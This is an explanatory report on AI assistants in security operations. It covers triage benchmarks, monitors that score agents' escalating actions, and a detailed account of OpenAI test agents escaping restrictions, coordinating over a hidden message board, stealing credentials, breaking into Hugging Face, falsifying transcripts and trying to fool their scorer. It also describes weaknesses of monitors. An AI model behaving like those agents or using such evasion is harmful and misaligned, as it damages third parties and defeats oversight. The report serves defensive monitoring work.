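A SOC may not even want probes caught. If AIDA forwarded every attack attempt that compromised nothing, analysts in the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured would receive about 6,500 alerts on the quietest day. AIDA's own costs would be more manageable, at roughly $2,600 that day and $14,600 on the busiest.

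Replayed logs also make investigation easier because the intruder can't respond to the assistant or delete records during the search. The published findings concern empty searches rather than failed ones, so they don't show what AIDA would do if an important log went offline. The data also lack some of the evidence that a company would use. Tsegai and colleagues note that change records, approved maintenance and the purpose of an account or machine could settle otherwise ambiguous alerts, and that a SOC could give AIDA access to this information. Resolving the payroll alert depends on it.

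Some attacks may be very hard to identify from the logs. Three of AIDA's seven misses involved a log line that differed from one in benign activity only in the time and a process number.

The main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and newer models might do better with any of the six designs. Results in the 300-alert test varied widely by model. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a company can run itself, AIDA made as many errors as with GPT-4.1. It missed 21 of the 54 attacks with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 49 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B it missed none but raised 31 false alarms. Extra rounds of investigation corrected seven decisions with GPT-OSS and made no correct ones wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 wrong. A team that changes the model behind its assistant should therefore assume that the old error rates no longer apply.

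A second scenario gives some evidence that AIDA isn't limited to one set of logs. The intruder's activity in this scenario included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 (about 6%) were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. Because there were only 20 attacks, the true share that AIDA misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

The one miss shows a weakness in the design. The challenger and judge can't run their own searches, so they can easily overlook the same gaps in the evidence as the investigator. In this case, an intruder was trying many web addresses in quick succession, and the alert concerned one of them. The investigator searched for that exact address, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The challenger and judge saw the same evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert.

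### Assistants that are given the logs, and assistants that can say "uncertain"

When researchers give models the relevant logs, the typical error is instead to flag benign activity. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logs from known attacks and from ordinary activity. In the triage test based on a large public dataset, every model caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the benign log sections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any section of that attack's log, so a model that flagged almost everything was bound to score well.

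Together with ALERT-BENCH, this suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the problem, because the models readily raised the alarm when someone else had found it. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different models, logs and instructions.

Other benchmarks don't test how models handle missing evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic, and assumed that everything needed for the analysis was "intact and accessible". A good score on such a test shows that a model can read the evidence, but not that it would notice if some were missing.

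An assistant can also be allowed to answer "uncertain". In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) let four models answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or request one more round of searches. The alert's only text was "Suspicious behaviour". Each model judged the same attack 100 times with only a summary of the network alerts, and 100 times with searches of the logs.

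| Model | "Malicious" without searches | "Benign" without searches | "Malicious" with searches | "Benign" with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 35% | 95% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 100% | 81% | 4% |

The remaining answers were "uncertain". Without searches, no model identified the attack. GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain", while Gemma always called the attack benign, so adding an "uncertain" option does not guarantee that a model will use it.

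A model can also answer "uncertain" too often. GPT-5-mini did so in all 100 runs where the activity was benign, even with searches. It would never miss this attack, but it would save an analyst no work on the benign case. The whole test used one attack, one quiet period and an invented alert, so the percentages measure how consistent the models were more than how accurate they would be in a SOC.

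What happens after an "uncertain" verdict matters as much as the verdict. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that uses several agents to gather evidence and was built partly by employees of the vendor Fluency Security. It has a category for alerts with insufficient evidence, but it counts them as "non-actionable", together with false alarms. This is the reverse of AIDA's standard. If the payroll company's change records were offline, an assistant following that scheme could correctly report that there was too little evidence to tell whether the login was an attack, and the alert would still not become an incident.

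Wei and colleagues report errors in a way that makes this risk hard to assess. They give CORTEX a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools. They calculate this rate from alerts that the system judged non-actionable, which would make it closer to a rate of wrong dismissals.

### What an evidence record should contain

A monitor needs a record of the investigation to find gaps in the evidence, because the assistant's conclusion can sound confident without mentioning them.

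In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to draw up a checklist for security reports. The practitioners wanted reports to state their assumptions, define what the analyst had examined and connect each conclusion to evidence. They also complained that reports often don't explain how the writer ruled out other explanations, such as a false alarm. The checklist is for human readers, but much of it also works for a monitor. Eilertsen and colleagues usefully keep separate counts of the searches the model planned, those that ran without error and those that returned something.

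For the payroll alert, a record that combines these ideas with AIDA's ledger might look like this.

| Field | Payroll entry | Gap that a monitor can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone move the payroll job? | A required question has no entry |
| Source, query and period | Change records for the payroll server, past seven days | The search covers the wrong system or dates |
| Outcome | Failed, timed out at 02:14 | The assistant treats a failure as an empty result |
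| New records found | None | The search returned only the original alert |
| Coverage | Server logs complete up to 02:05 | The logs stop before the login at 02:10 |
| Who can edit the source | Administrators only | A benign explanation relies on text that an outsider could have written |
| Other explanations considered | Stolen password, moved payroll job | The assistant considered only one |
| Open questions | What the decoded script does | The answer could change a proposed dismissal |
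| Evidence for the conclusion | Entries 3 and 5 | The cited entries don't exist, or all of them are empty searches |

Ordinary software should record the outcome of each search, as AIDA's executor does, because a language model might describe a timeout as "no results". The company should also list in advance the questions each type of alert requires. A log of completed searches alone won't reveal that the assistant skipped the change records, but a monitor can detect the omission by comparing the log with the list. It will still miss any question that isn't on the list.

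Coverage is the hardest field to fill in because it has to reflect both whether the logs are complete and how many attacks the search would find. A SOC can estimate this second part by running the search on logs of past or simulated attacks. If the search finds 18 of 20 attacks, an empty result is good evidence that the payroll alert is benign. If it finds only six, the assistant should keep looking or pass the alert to a person.

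## How risk builds up over a sequence of actions

Checks on single commands and conclusions can miss an escalation pattern. An assistant can make twenty decisions that each look acceptable and still end up with far more access than anyone meant to give it.

A single dangerous action is easier to deal with than risk that builds up over several actions. Wiping the payroll server is dangerous whatever the assistant did beforehand, so one rule about that command can stop it. But a rule about a single command won't catch an assistant that reads the payroll server's logs, then every other server's logs, and then obtains administrator rights to read whatever is left.

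### Signs of an escalation pattern

Risk may be building up when an assistant gains permissions it didn't have when the task began (wider access), or works on machines, accounts or data that the request didn't cover (wider scope). The assistant's methods can also be a sign. After a person or a rule denies it something, it may try to get it another way. It may use credentials that nobody issued for the task, such as a password it found in a script. It may also make unexpected contact with other AI agents, which can pass it information or access that its own permissions don't allow.

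Investigations can also grow for good reasons. If the payroll intruder has moved on to the file server, the assistant has to look there too. In a legitimate expansion, a finding usually justifies each extension, someone with the authority approves it, and the extra access ends when the work does. Asking for more access is a good sign if the assistant accepts the answer. Rerunning a search that timed out doesn't count as retrying after a refusal.

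### A running score

A monitor can track this growth by adding up small amounts of risk. Statisticians developed a method for this in the 1950s, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, to detect when a factory process was slowly drifting out of line:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the risk score of the latest step, S(t−1) is the total before that step, and k is an allowance for ordinary work that the monitor subtracts at each step. The total starts at zero. Suppose k is 0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 0.8. The step scores below are invented.

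| Step | What the payroll assistant does | Sign | x(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches every server's logs when the alert concerned one server | Wider scope | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Asks for the change records through a second tool after the first refuses | Retry after a refusal | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Obtains temporary administrator rights | Wider access | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Asks another team's assistant who uses the unfamiliar machine | Unexpected contact | 0.4 | 0.6 |
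| 5 | Logs in to that machine with an account it has never used before | Possibly a credential not issued for the task | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The alarm goes off at step five. No single step scores more than 0.5, so a monitor that compared each step's score separately with the same alarm level would not raise an alarm.

The allowance keeps long, ordinary investigations from setting off the alarm. If each routine search scored 0.05 and the monitor only added up the scores, the seventeenth search would take the total past 0.8. With the allowance, the total stays at zero no matter how many of these searches the assistant runs.

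Taking the maximum with zero prevents an assistant's harmless steps from offsetting later risky ones. Without this floor, twenty harmless steps scoring zero would bring the total to −4, and the five steps in the table would only raise it to −3.1.

Harmless steps erase earlier risk from the score, which is a serious weakness. If the assistant runs one routine search, scoring zero, after each of the first four steps, the total never rises above 0.3. An attacker could add such searches deliberately, and an honest but overreaching assistant would do so by accident because most of its work is searching logs. The score could instead count only steps that change something or extend access. Another remedy is to keep a separate list of the access the assistant holds and remove an entry only when the assistant gives up that access.

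The running score also can't replace the check on each command. If step scores range from 0 to 1, even the worst action would raise a total of zero to only 0.8, which doesn't pass the alarm level.

### An honest responder with the same score

An honest assistant or a human analyst could produce the same five scores while investigating a real intruder, and the difference would appear in records that the score does not include.

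| Step | Innocent explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same script turned up on a second server | A search result from before the wider search |
| 2 | The analyst told the assistant to use the second tool | The analyst's instruction |
| 3 | The person leading the response granted the rights for two hours | An approval with a name and an expiry time |
| 4 | Company procedure sends such questions to that assistant | The procedure and a log of the exchange |
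| 5 | The account is one the company keeps for emergencies | An entry showing who released the account, and for which alert |

If the assistant had found the account's password in the decoded script, there would be no entry recording its release, and step five's high score would be justified.

The monitor can use these records in scoring. If it finds valid approvals for steps three and five and scores each step 0.1, the total ends at 0.2, well below the alarm threshold. The approvals have to come from a system that the assistant can't write to, or the assistant could approve its own actions.

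This will still produce false alarms, because people sometimes approve actions by phone at night and record the approval later. The alarm therefore needs to include details the night analyst can check, which a risk score of 0.9 does not provide. If the alarm lists the five steps and notes that no approval has been recorded for the administrator rights, the analyst can resolve it with one phone call.

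### Signals at OpenAI from May to July

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of escalation involving AI agents so far. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with many of the company's usual safeguards turned off. The incident shows what the signals looked like as they arrived and how people responded. Because the agents were being tested under these conditions and weren't defending a network, it isn't evidence of how often a SOC assistant would behave this way.

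Most of the chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents stuck on tasks try to get around their restrictions and leave each other notes | None recorded at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in an internal service | An internal team notices at around this time |
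| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over that service | Responders discover this on 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports agents probing the research network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity | Responders take it offline and rebuild it, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and collect exposed Hugging Face credentials | None recorded at the time |
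| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual requests inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation that day |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI finds match those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved |

The pattern began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get Artifactory, an internal service that supplies agents with software packages, to fetch outside material. That failed, but the agent found that it could write files there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, used Artifactory to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and replied, and the service became a message board.

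OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for the service, so this didn't require hacking. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face access token that someone had accidentally made public. By then four of the five signs had appeared within a week: agents had found a way around a block, worked outside the task's scope, used a borrowed credential and contacted each other. They gained wider access on 26 May, when they reached the internet.

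Accounts differ on what OpenAI did next. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI disallowed the internet access after people noticed it, but that agents kept exploiting flaws through June. The technical report says the access was already disallowed when the team saw it, and records no specific response. Either way, the behaviour continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read messages left by earlier ones.

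The clearest chance to stop the run came on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways to connect. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

OpenAI hasn't explained that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises its report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. A charitable explanation is that agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. A port sweep would be alarming from the payroll assistant, but it is weak evidence of a problem in a hacking exercise. The message board was much stronger evidence, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated and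 nothing in the exercise called for them to talk to one another. Staff may also have handled many similar alerts that were harmless. Without knowing how many, it's hard to say how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

The July outage gave OpenAI another chance, and this time responders found the administrator takeover. They removed the shared password from new work, blocked the flaws they knew about and told Artifactory's developer. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The responders of 27 June had seen the board eight days earlier, so the information evidently hadn't reached those leaders.

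The responders fixed a software flaw but did not change the models that had exploited it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. In effect, the rebuild had reset the running score to zero. It would have been better to tie the score to the models and the evaluation, because the risk came from them.

### When the steps belong to different agents

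A running score for each agent would have missed much of this pattern even without a reset. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

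The agents divided up the work. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could get them. If five different agents had each taken one step in the payroll table, the highest individual score would have been 0.3.

A monitor can deal with this by also keeping a total for each thing the agents share, such as a service, a credential or a target. All the notes on the Artifactory board would then have counted towards one score. A shared total also includes everyone's harmless activity, so a team has to set the allowance for that total from the normal traffic on that service.

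The step scores also need to reflect severity, because the number of events can stay flat while the behaviour gets worse. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

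Getting stuck was a useful warning sign. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to take part in the discussions.

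A SOC assistant can get stuck for more ordinary reasons. If the change records are offline and the analyst has told it to resolve the alert, the payroll assistant can't complete its task as intended. A monitor could watch more closely after several failed attempts, and the company could accept "I couldn't find out" as an answer.

### How Hugging Face connected its signals

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of the same campaign. According to the timeline, the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Many of the early actions took place on an outside company's systems, which the agents used as a base. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours after they first ran code on those servers,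 they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to triage security records and separate real signals from daily noise. The company says the system exposed the intrusion by connecting several of those signals.

A made-up example shows why connecting signals helps. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and three kinds of unusual event each affect 1% of them on an ordinary day. Analysts would see about 30 such events a day and soon learn to ignore them. If the events are unrelated, all three will hit the same server on the same day only about once every three years. In practice they often are related, because a faulty software update can cause all three at once. A language model can help here by reading the update notice along with the alerts.

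The correlation came late, though. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports the company's later finding that several security systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority enough, and the signals weren't connected while it was under way. This fits the original announcement if the system connected them only after much of the damage was done. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and about two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on the preceding Saturday and Sunday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

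The delay mattered more because the agents acted quickly. According to noze, they took 7,677 actions on the Saturday, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, they would have taken about 400 more during a 75-minute investigation.

The agents had also disguised some of their traffic. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and the team found the rest after working out how to decode the records. A running score has the same limitation, because it can only add up steps that the monitor can read.

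The team also used language models to help with the investigation, but commercial providers' guardrails blocked some of its requests, and it switched to a model it ran itself.

### How long each organisation took to understand

Hugging Face cut off the agents about two and a half days after they first extracted secrets from its servers. By then it knew it had an intruder, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind the attack or that the agents belonged to an AI company running a test.

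OpenAI, by contrast, knew whose agents they were but not how far they had gone. It concluded that its agents were probably involved 55 days after the observation in late May and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their findings almost by accident. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

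Hugging Face and OpenAI faced different detection problems, so it would be unfair to conclude from these dates that Hugging Face was simply better at detection. Hugging Face was looking at an attack on live systems, where almost any sign of an intruder matters, while OpenAI had to distinguish unauthorised hacking from authorised hacking. But OpenAI also had advantages, since it controlled the agents, could read their reasoning and could have stopped the evaluation at any time.

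Investigators still don't fully agree on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The signs of escalation were the same under both explanations.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because, after the service came back, the agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. A monitor would have had about 52 hours to detect the activity and still raise an alert a full day ahead.

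In those 52 hours, agents did plenty that a monitor could have noticed. They rebuilt the message board, took control of the machine hosting their test environment and broke into a system belonging to a customer of another cloud company. They also wrote about it openly. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In a separate preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran recordings of some agents through a tool that reviews risky actions before they run, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This suggests that an AI reviewer could recognise the behaviour, although the tool isn't the monitor in the claim.

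OpenAI makes the claim in one sentence of the technical report. It doesn't say whether it replayed the July records through the monitor, which event would have triggered the alert, or how many false alarms the same settings would have produced.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked its report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but they didn't see the report before publication, and the scope of their work didn't include confirming its claims or judging the planned fixes. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but didn't list which ones.

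The claim that this monitoring would have detected the incident is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI revised and expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew exactly what the agents had done. A monitor designed with an attack in mind should catch that attack, but this is little evidence that it would catch the next one.

False alarms matter just as much. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a low false-alarm rate could have produced enough false alarms to hide the real one.

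The records may also be less reliable than the claim assumes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The changes were always small and made it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be correct if the monitors use a separate log. Future agents may also reveal less in their reasoning, as OpenAI has already found with GPT-6 Astra.

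A better test would fix the monitor's settings first, mix the records from June and July with records from ordinary evaluations, and have an outside group count the correct and false alarms. It should also include incidents that OpenAI didn't know about when it designed the monitor.

### Detecting a pattern and acting on it

Even if the claim is correct, it concerns only detection, and OpenAI had already detected part of the pattern. People saw the message board in May, and a tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's assessment that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An alert on 9 July might have led to another decision to let the run continue.

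The events of 19 July show how much can happen between an alert and a response. A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool itself (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By 16:48 an agent had created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. They could have paused it while they worked out what the alert meant, though the investigation wasn't unusually slow given that they had to do this first.

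Whether to pause an evaluation depends on what the pause costs and what harm it might prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-day pause costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company costs $10 million. Pausing then makes sense if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a break-in. A test is usually much cheaper to interrupt than a payroll server, so staff should need less evidence to interrupt it.

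Acting on a pattern also requires someone who can see all of it. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the message board in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders handling the outage in July each had part of the history, and no part looked like an emergency to the people who saw it. In a SOC, this can happen at a shift change. If the evening analyst approves the payroll assistant's wider searches and the night analyst approves its administrator rights, each has made a reasonable decision about one step. The alarm has to include the earlier steps and go to someone with the authority to withdraw the access.

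Since the incident, OpenAI has been defining which behaviours staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the authority to pause or stop the activity. It also now expects teams to pause if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

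## When to act automatically and when to ask a person first

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert automatically, but the evaluation kept running for more than five and a half hours because a person had to decide to stop it. A company can automate the alert and leave the response to people, or automate both. Debates about whether to "keep a human in the loop" often treat automating the alert and automating the response as a single choice.

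### Alarms, actions and pauses

At 02:20, the payroll company's software could do any of these without asking anyone:

- **Raise an alarm.** The night analyst gets a message. A mistaken alarm costs a few minutes of attention, and nothing changes on the server.
- **Act.** The software blocks the unfamiliar machine or disables the service account.
- **Pause.** The software holds something until a person answers.

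The effect of a pause depends on what the software holds. If a monitor holds the assistant's request to disable the account, payroll can keep running for now, but any intruder can also keep using the account. If the software freezes the service account's activity instead, it stops the intruder but may also stop payroll. Freezing the account is a form of containment and is no safer when it is called a pause.

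Under human approval, the system waits for a person to agree before it acts, while under human supervision it acts as a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. A slow reviewer gives an attacker more time in the first case and leaves a mistaken action in place for longer in the second.

Supervision is little use for an action that nobody can reverse, such as wiping a server without a backup. A company that bases the AI's authority on the consequences of each action will already require approval for that. The choice is harder for actions like blocking an unfamiliar machine, where either supervision or prior approval could be reasonable.

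### The argument for acting first

The argument for automatic action goes like this:

1. Attackers can move faster than people can review an alert.
2. If an attack is real, delay adds to the loss.
3. Some of the responses that would stop it are cheap to undo.
4. So the system should carry out those responses immediately, and a person should check them afterwards.

The security industry's best-known measure of attacker speed is CrowdStrike's "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to spread to a second machine. The average fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* gives similar averages from ReliaQuest, another security company. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time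 metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) collects figures from several other firms.

| Firm | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Spread to a second machine, 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| ReliaQuest | Spread to a second machine, 2025 | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest |
| Unit 42 (Palo Alto Networks) | First access to data theft, in its fastest cases | 72 minutes |
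| Mandiant | First access to handing that access to another criminal group, 2025 | 22 seconds (median) |
| Amazon | One AI agent's complete attack on a decoy system, July 2026 | 12 minutes 42 seconds |

These firms timed different things, so the table isn't a ranking. The easiest figure to misread is Mandiant's 22 seconds, which is how quickly one group of attackers handed access to another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that such handovers appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, and that the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. In one of these cases, the second group did nothing by hand for about 70 minutes.

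Mandiant also found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. A ten-minute review makes little difference when a spy has already been reading email for four months, unless the spy is about to do something drastic.

AI attackers strengthen the case for responding quickly. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. At that rate, an agent would issue 250 commands during a ten-minute review and nearly 1,900 during a 75-minute investigation. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the domain controller.

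CrowdStrike is now moving away from measuring breakout time, the gap between entry and spread, because its executives think that gap has almost vanished. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company's annual report makes a similar but less detailed claim that AI has cut the time needed for credential discovery, movement between machines and data theft from "days to minutes". All these companies sell products for responding faster, but their figures show the same trend, and it seems safe to accept that some attacks move too fast for any human reviewer.

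Delay adds to the loss only if the attacker can still do damage that the response would prevent. TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* mentions an intrusion in which data theft began four minutes after entry. If the alert comes after the data has been stolen, isolating the machine may prevent further theft but can't bring the data back.

Approval may also be a small part of the delay. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. According to Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to meet in person and work out a plan. Removing an approval step would have saved them very little time. They might have contained the attack much sooner if they had prepared a containment action in advance.

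ReliaQuest claims that containment takes four minutes on average with its AI, compared with 16 hours by hand. The comparison doesn't separate the time saved by skipping approval from the time saved by faster investigation.

A mistaken response does little harm only if somebody notices and reverses it in time. Unblocking the payroll machine takes a moment, but someone has to do it before 06:00. The argument therefore works for narrow, reversible responses to attacks in progress, when a person will be available to check the result soon enough.

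### The argument for asking first

A person may know something about the company that the assistant doesn't. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that context is the one advantage defenders have over attackers, because they know the business, the environment and how its users normally behave. For example, an analyst may remember a colleague saying at lunch that the payroll job was moving to a new machine.

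But the company could have recorded much of this context. An outsourced analyst at 02:20 may never have heard of the payroll deadline, while an assistant connected to an up-to-date calendar would find it at once. Local knowledge is a good reason for human review when the reviewer has it and the assistant doesn't. Otherwise, the company would do better to fix its records.

The risk of rare, very large mistakes is harder to assess. Suppose one automatic isolation in 1,000 causes a $5 million outage and the rest cause no harm. The average cost is $5,000 per isolation, but a team that ran a trial of 100 isolations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no outage, and could easily conclude that automatic isolation costs nothing.

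Asking a person first would prevent these outages only if that person recognised the dangerous case, which may be as unfamiliar to them as to the assistant. Limiting how many machines the assistant can isolate in an hour, and blocking it from acting on certain systems, would reduce the largest losses even if no one recognised the danger. These restrictions would also stop the assistant from containing an attack that really had spread to hundreds of machines, so someone needs to be able to lift the limit quickly.

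Attackers can also provoke a response that harms the company. If the company automatically disables any service account that runs an encoded script from an unfamiliar machine, an attacker who wants payroll to fail only has to steal the payroll account's password and run a harmless encoded script. More accurate detection doesn't help here, because the assistant would be right that this was an attack and would still give the attacker what they wanted by disabling the account.

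Asking an analyst helps if they consider who would benefit from the response. But they see the same evidence as the assistant and might well approve the response. Responses that hurt the attacker more than the company are usually better. Blocking only the unfamiliar machine does that, as long as payroll still runs from its usual place.

An attacker who knows that a person reviews every request before the system acts can also target that review, by setting off alerts all night to keep the reviewer busy.

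### A threshold for acting without waiting

Both arguments depend on how likely the attack is, how much harm a mistake would do and how long a review would take, and a simple rule combines these three factors.

Let p be the chance that the payroll alert is a real attack, C the cost of acting if it isn't, and L the extra loss that an attack would cause while the assistant waits for a reviewer. If the assistant blocks the machine now, its expected loss from a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, its expected loss from the delay is p × L. Acting now is better when

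(1 − p) × C < p × L

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), so the assistant should act now if

p > C / (C + L)

The rule leaves out the disruption caused by containing a real attack, because the reviewer would approve containment and the disruption would happen either way.

Suppose that wrongly blocking the unfamiliar machine costs $20,000 on average. These figures are invented.

| Wait for a reviewer | Mistaken block (C) | Extra loss while waiting (L) | Act now if the chance of an attack exceeds |
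|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.67 |
| Four hours | $20,000 | $180,000 | 0.10 |

If the chance of an attack is 30%, acting now has an expected loss of $14,000. Waiting ten minutes for a person to answer has an expected loss of $3,000, so the assistant should ask. Waiting four hours has an expected loss of $54,000, so the assistant should act now, even though the evidence about the login is the same.

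The rule assumes that review is free and that the reviewer is always right. Both assumptions favour asking, but reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer dismissed one real attack in ten, and each dismissed attack cost another $190,000, the threshold for the ten-minute wait would fall from 0.67 to about 0.41.

Other assumptions bias the rule towards acting. One is that the block would stop the attack. If it worked only half the time, acting now would prevent half of the $10,000 loss, and the threshold would rise to 0.80. The rule also leaves out provoked responses, where acting does harm even though the attack is real.

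The assistant also has to estimate p, and when a language model outputs "90% confidence", it may be right much less than 90% of the time. A SOC can check the estimates by comparing past ones with the results of later investigations, though missed attacks will distort the comparison.

The least obvious assumption is that C stays the same however long the reviewer takes. If the machine can't be restored until a person has checked it, a mistaken block also costs more the longer the review takes. Suppose the block costs $2,000 a minute and an attack costs $1,000 a minute. The threshold is then 0.67 whether the wait is ten minutes or four hours, because both costs grow in proportion to the wait. A longer wait strengthens the case for acting automatically only when the cost of a mistake grows more slowly than the damage from an attack.

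A mistaken block on payroll does very little harm if someone lifts it by 05:30, but it could do a great deal if it lasts past 06:00. There is therefore time to act first and check afterwards at 02:20, but not at 05:50.

### How the review queue changes the answer

The wait depends on how many other cases the reviewer has. Suppose one analyst handles 12 cases an hour on average, in order of arrival. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest queueing model gives

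average time to a decision = 1 / (12 − arrivals per hour) hours

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
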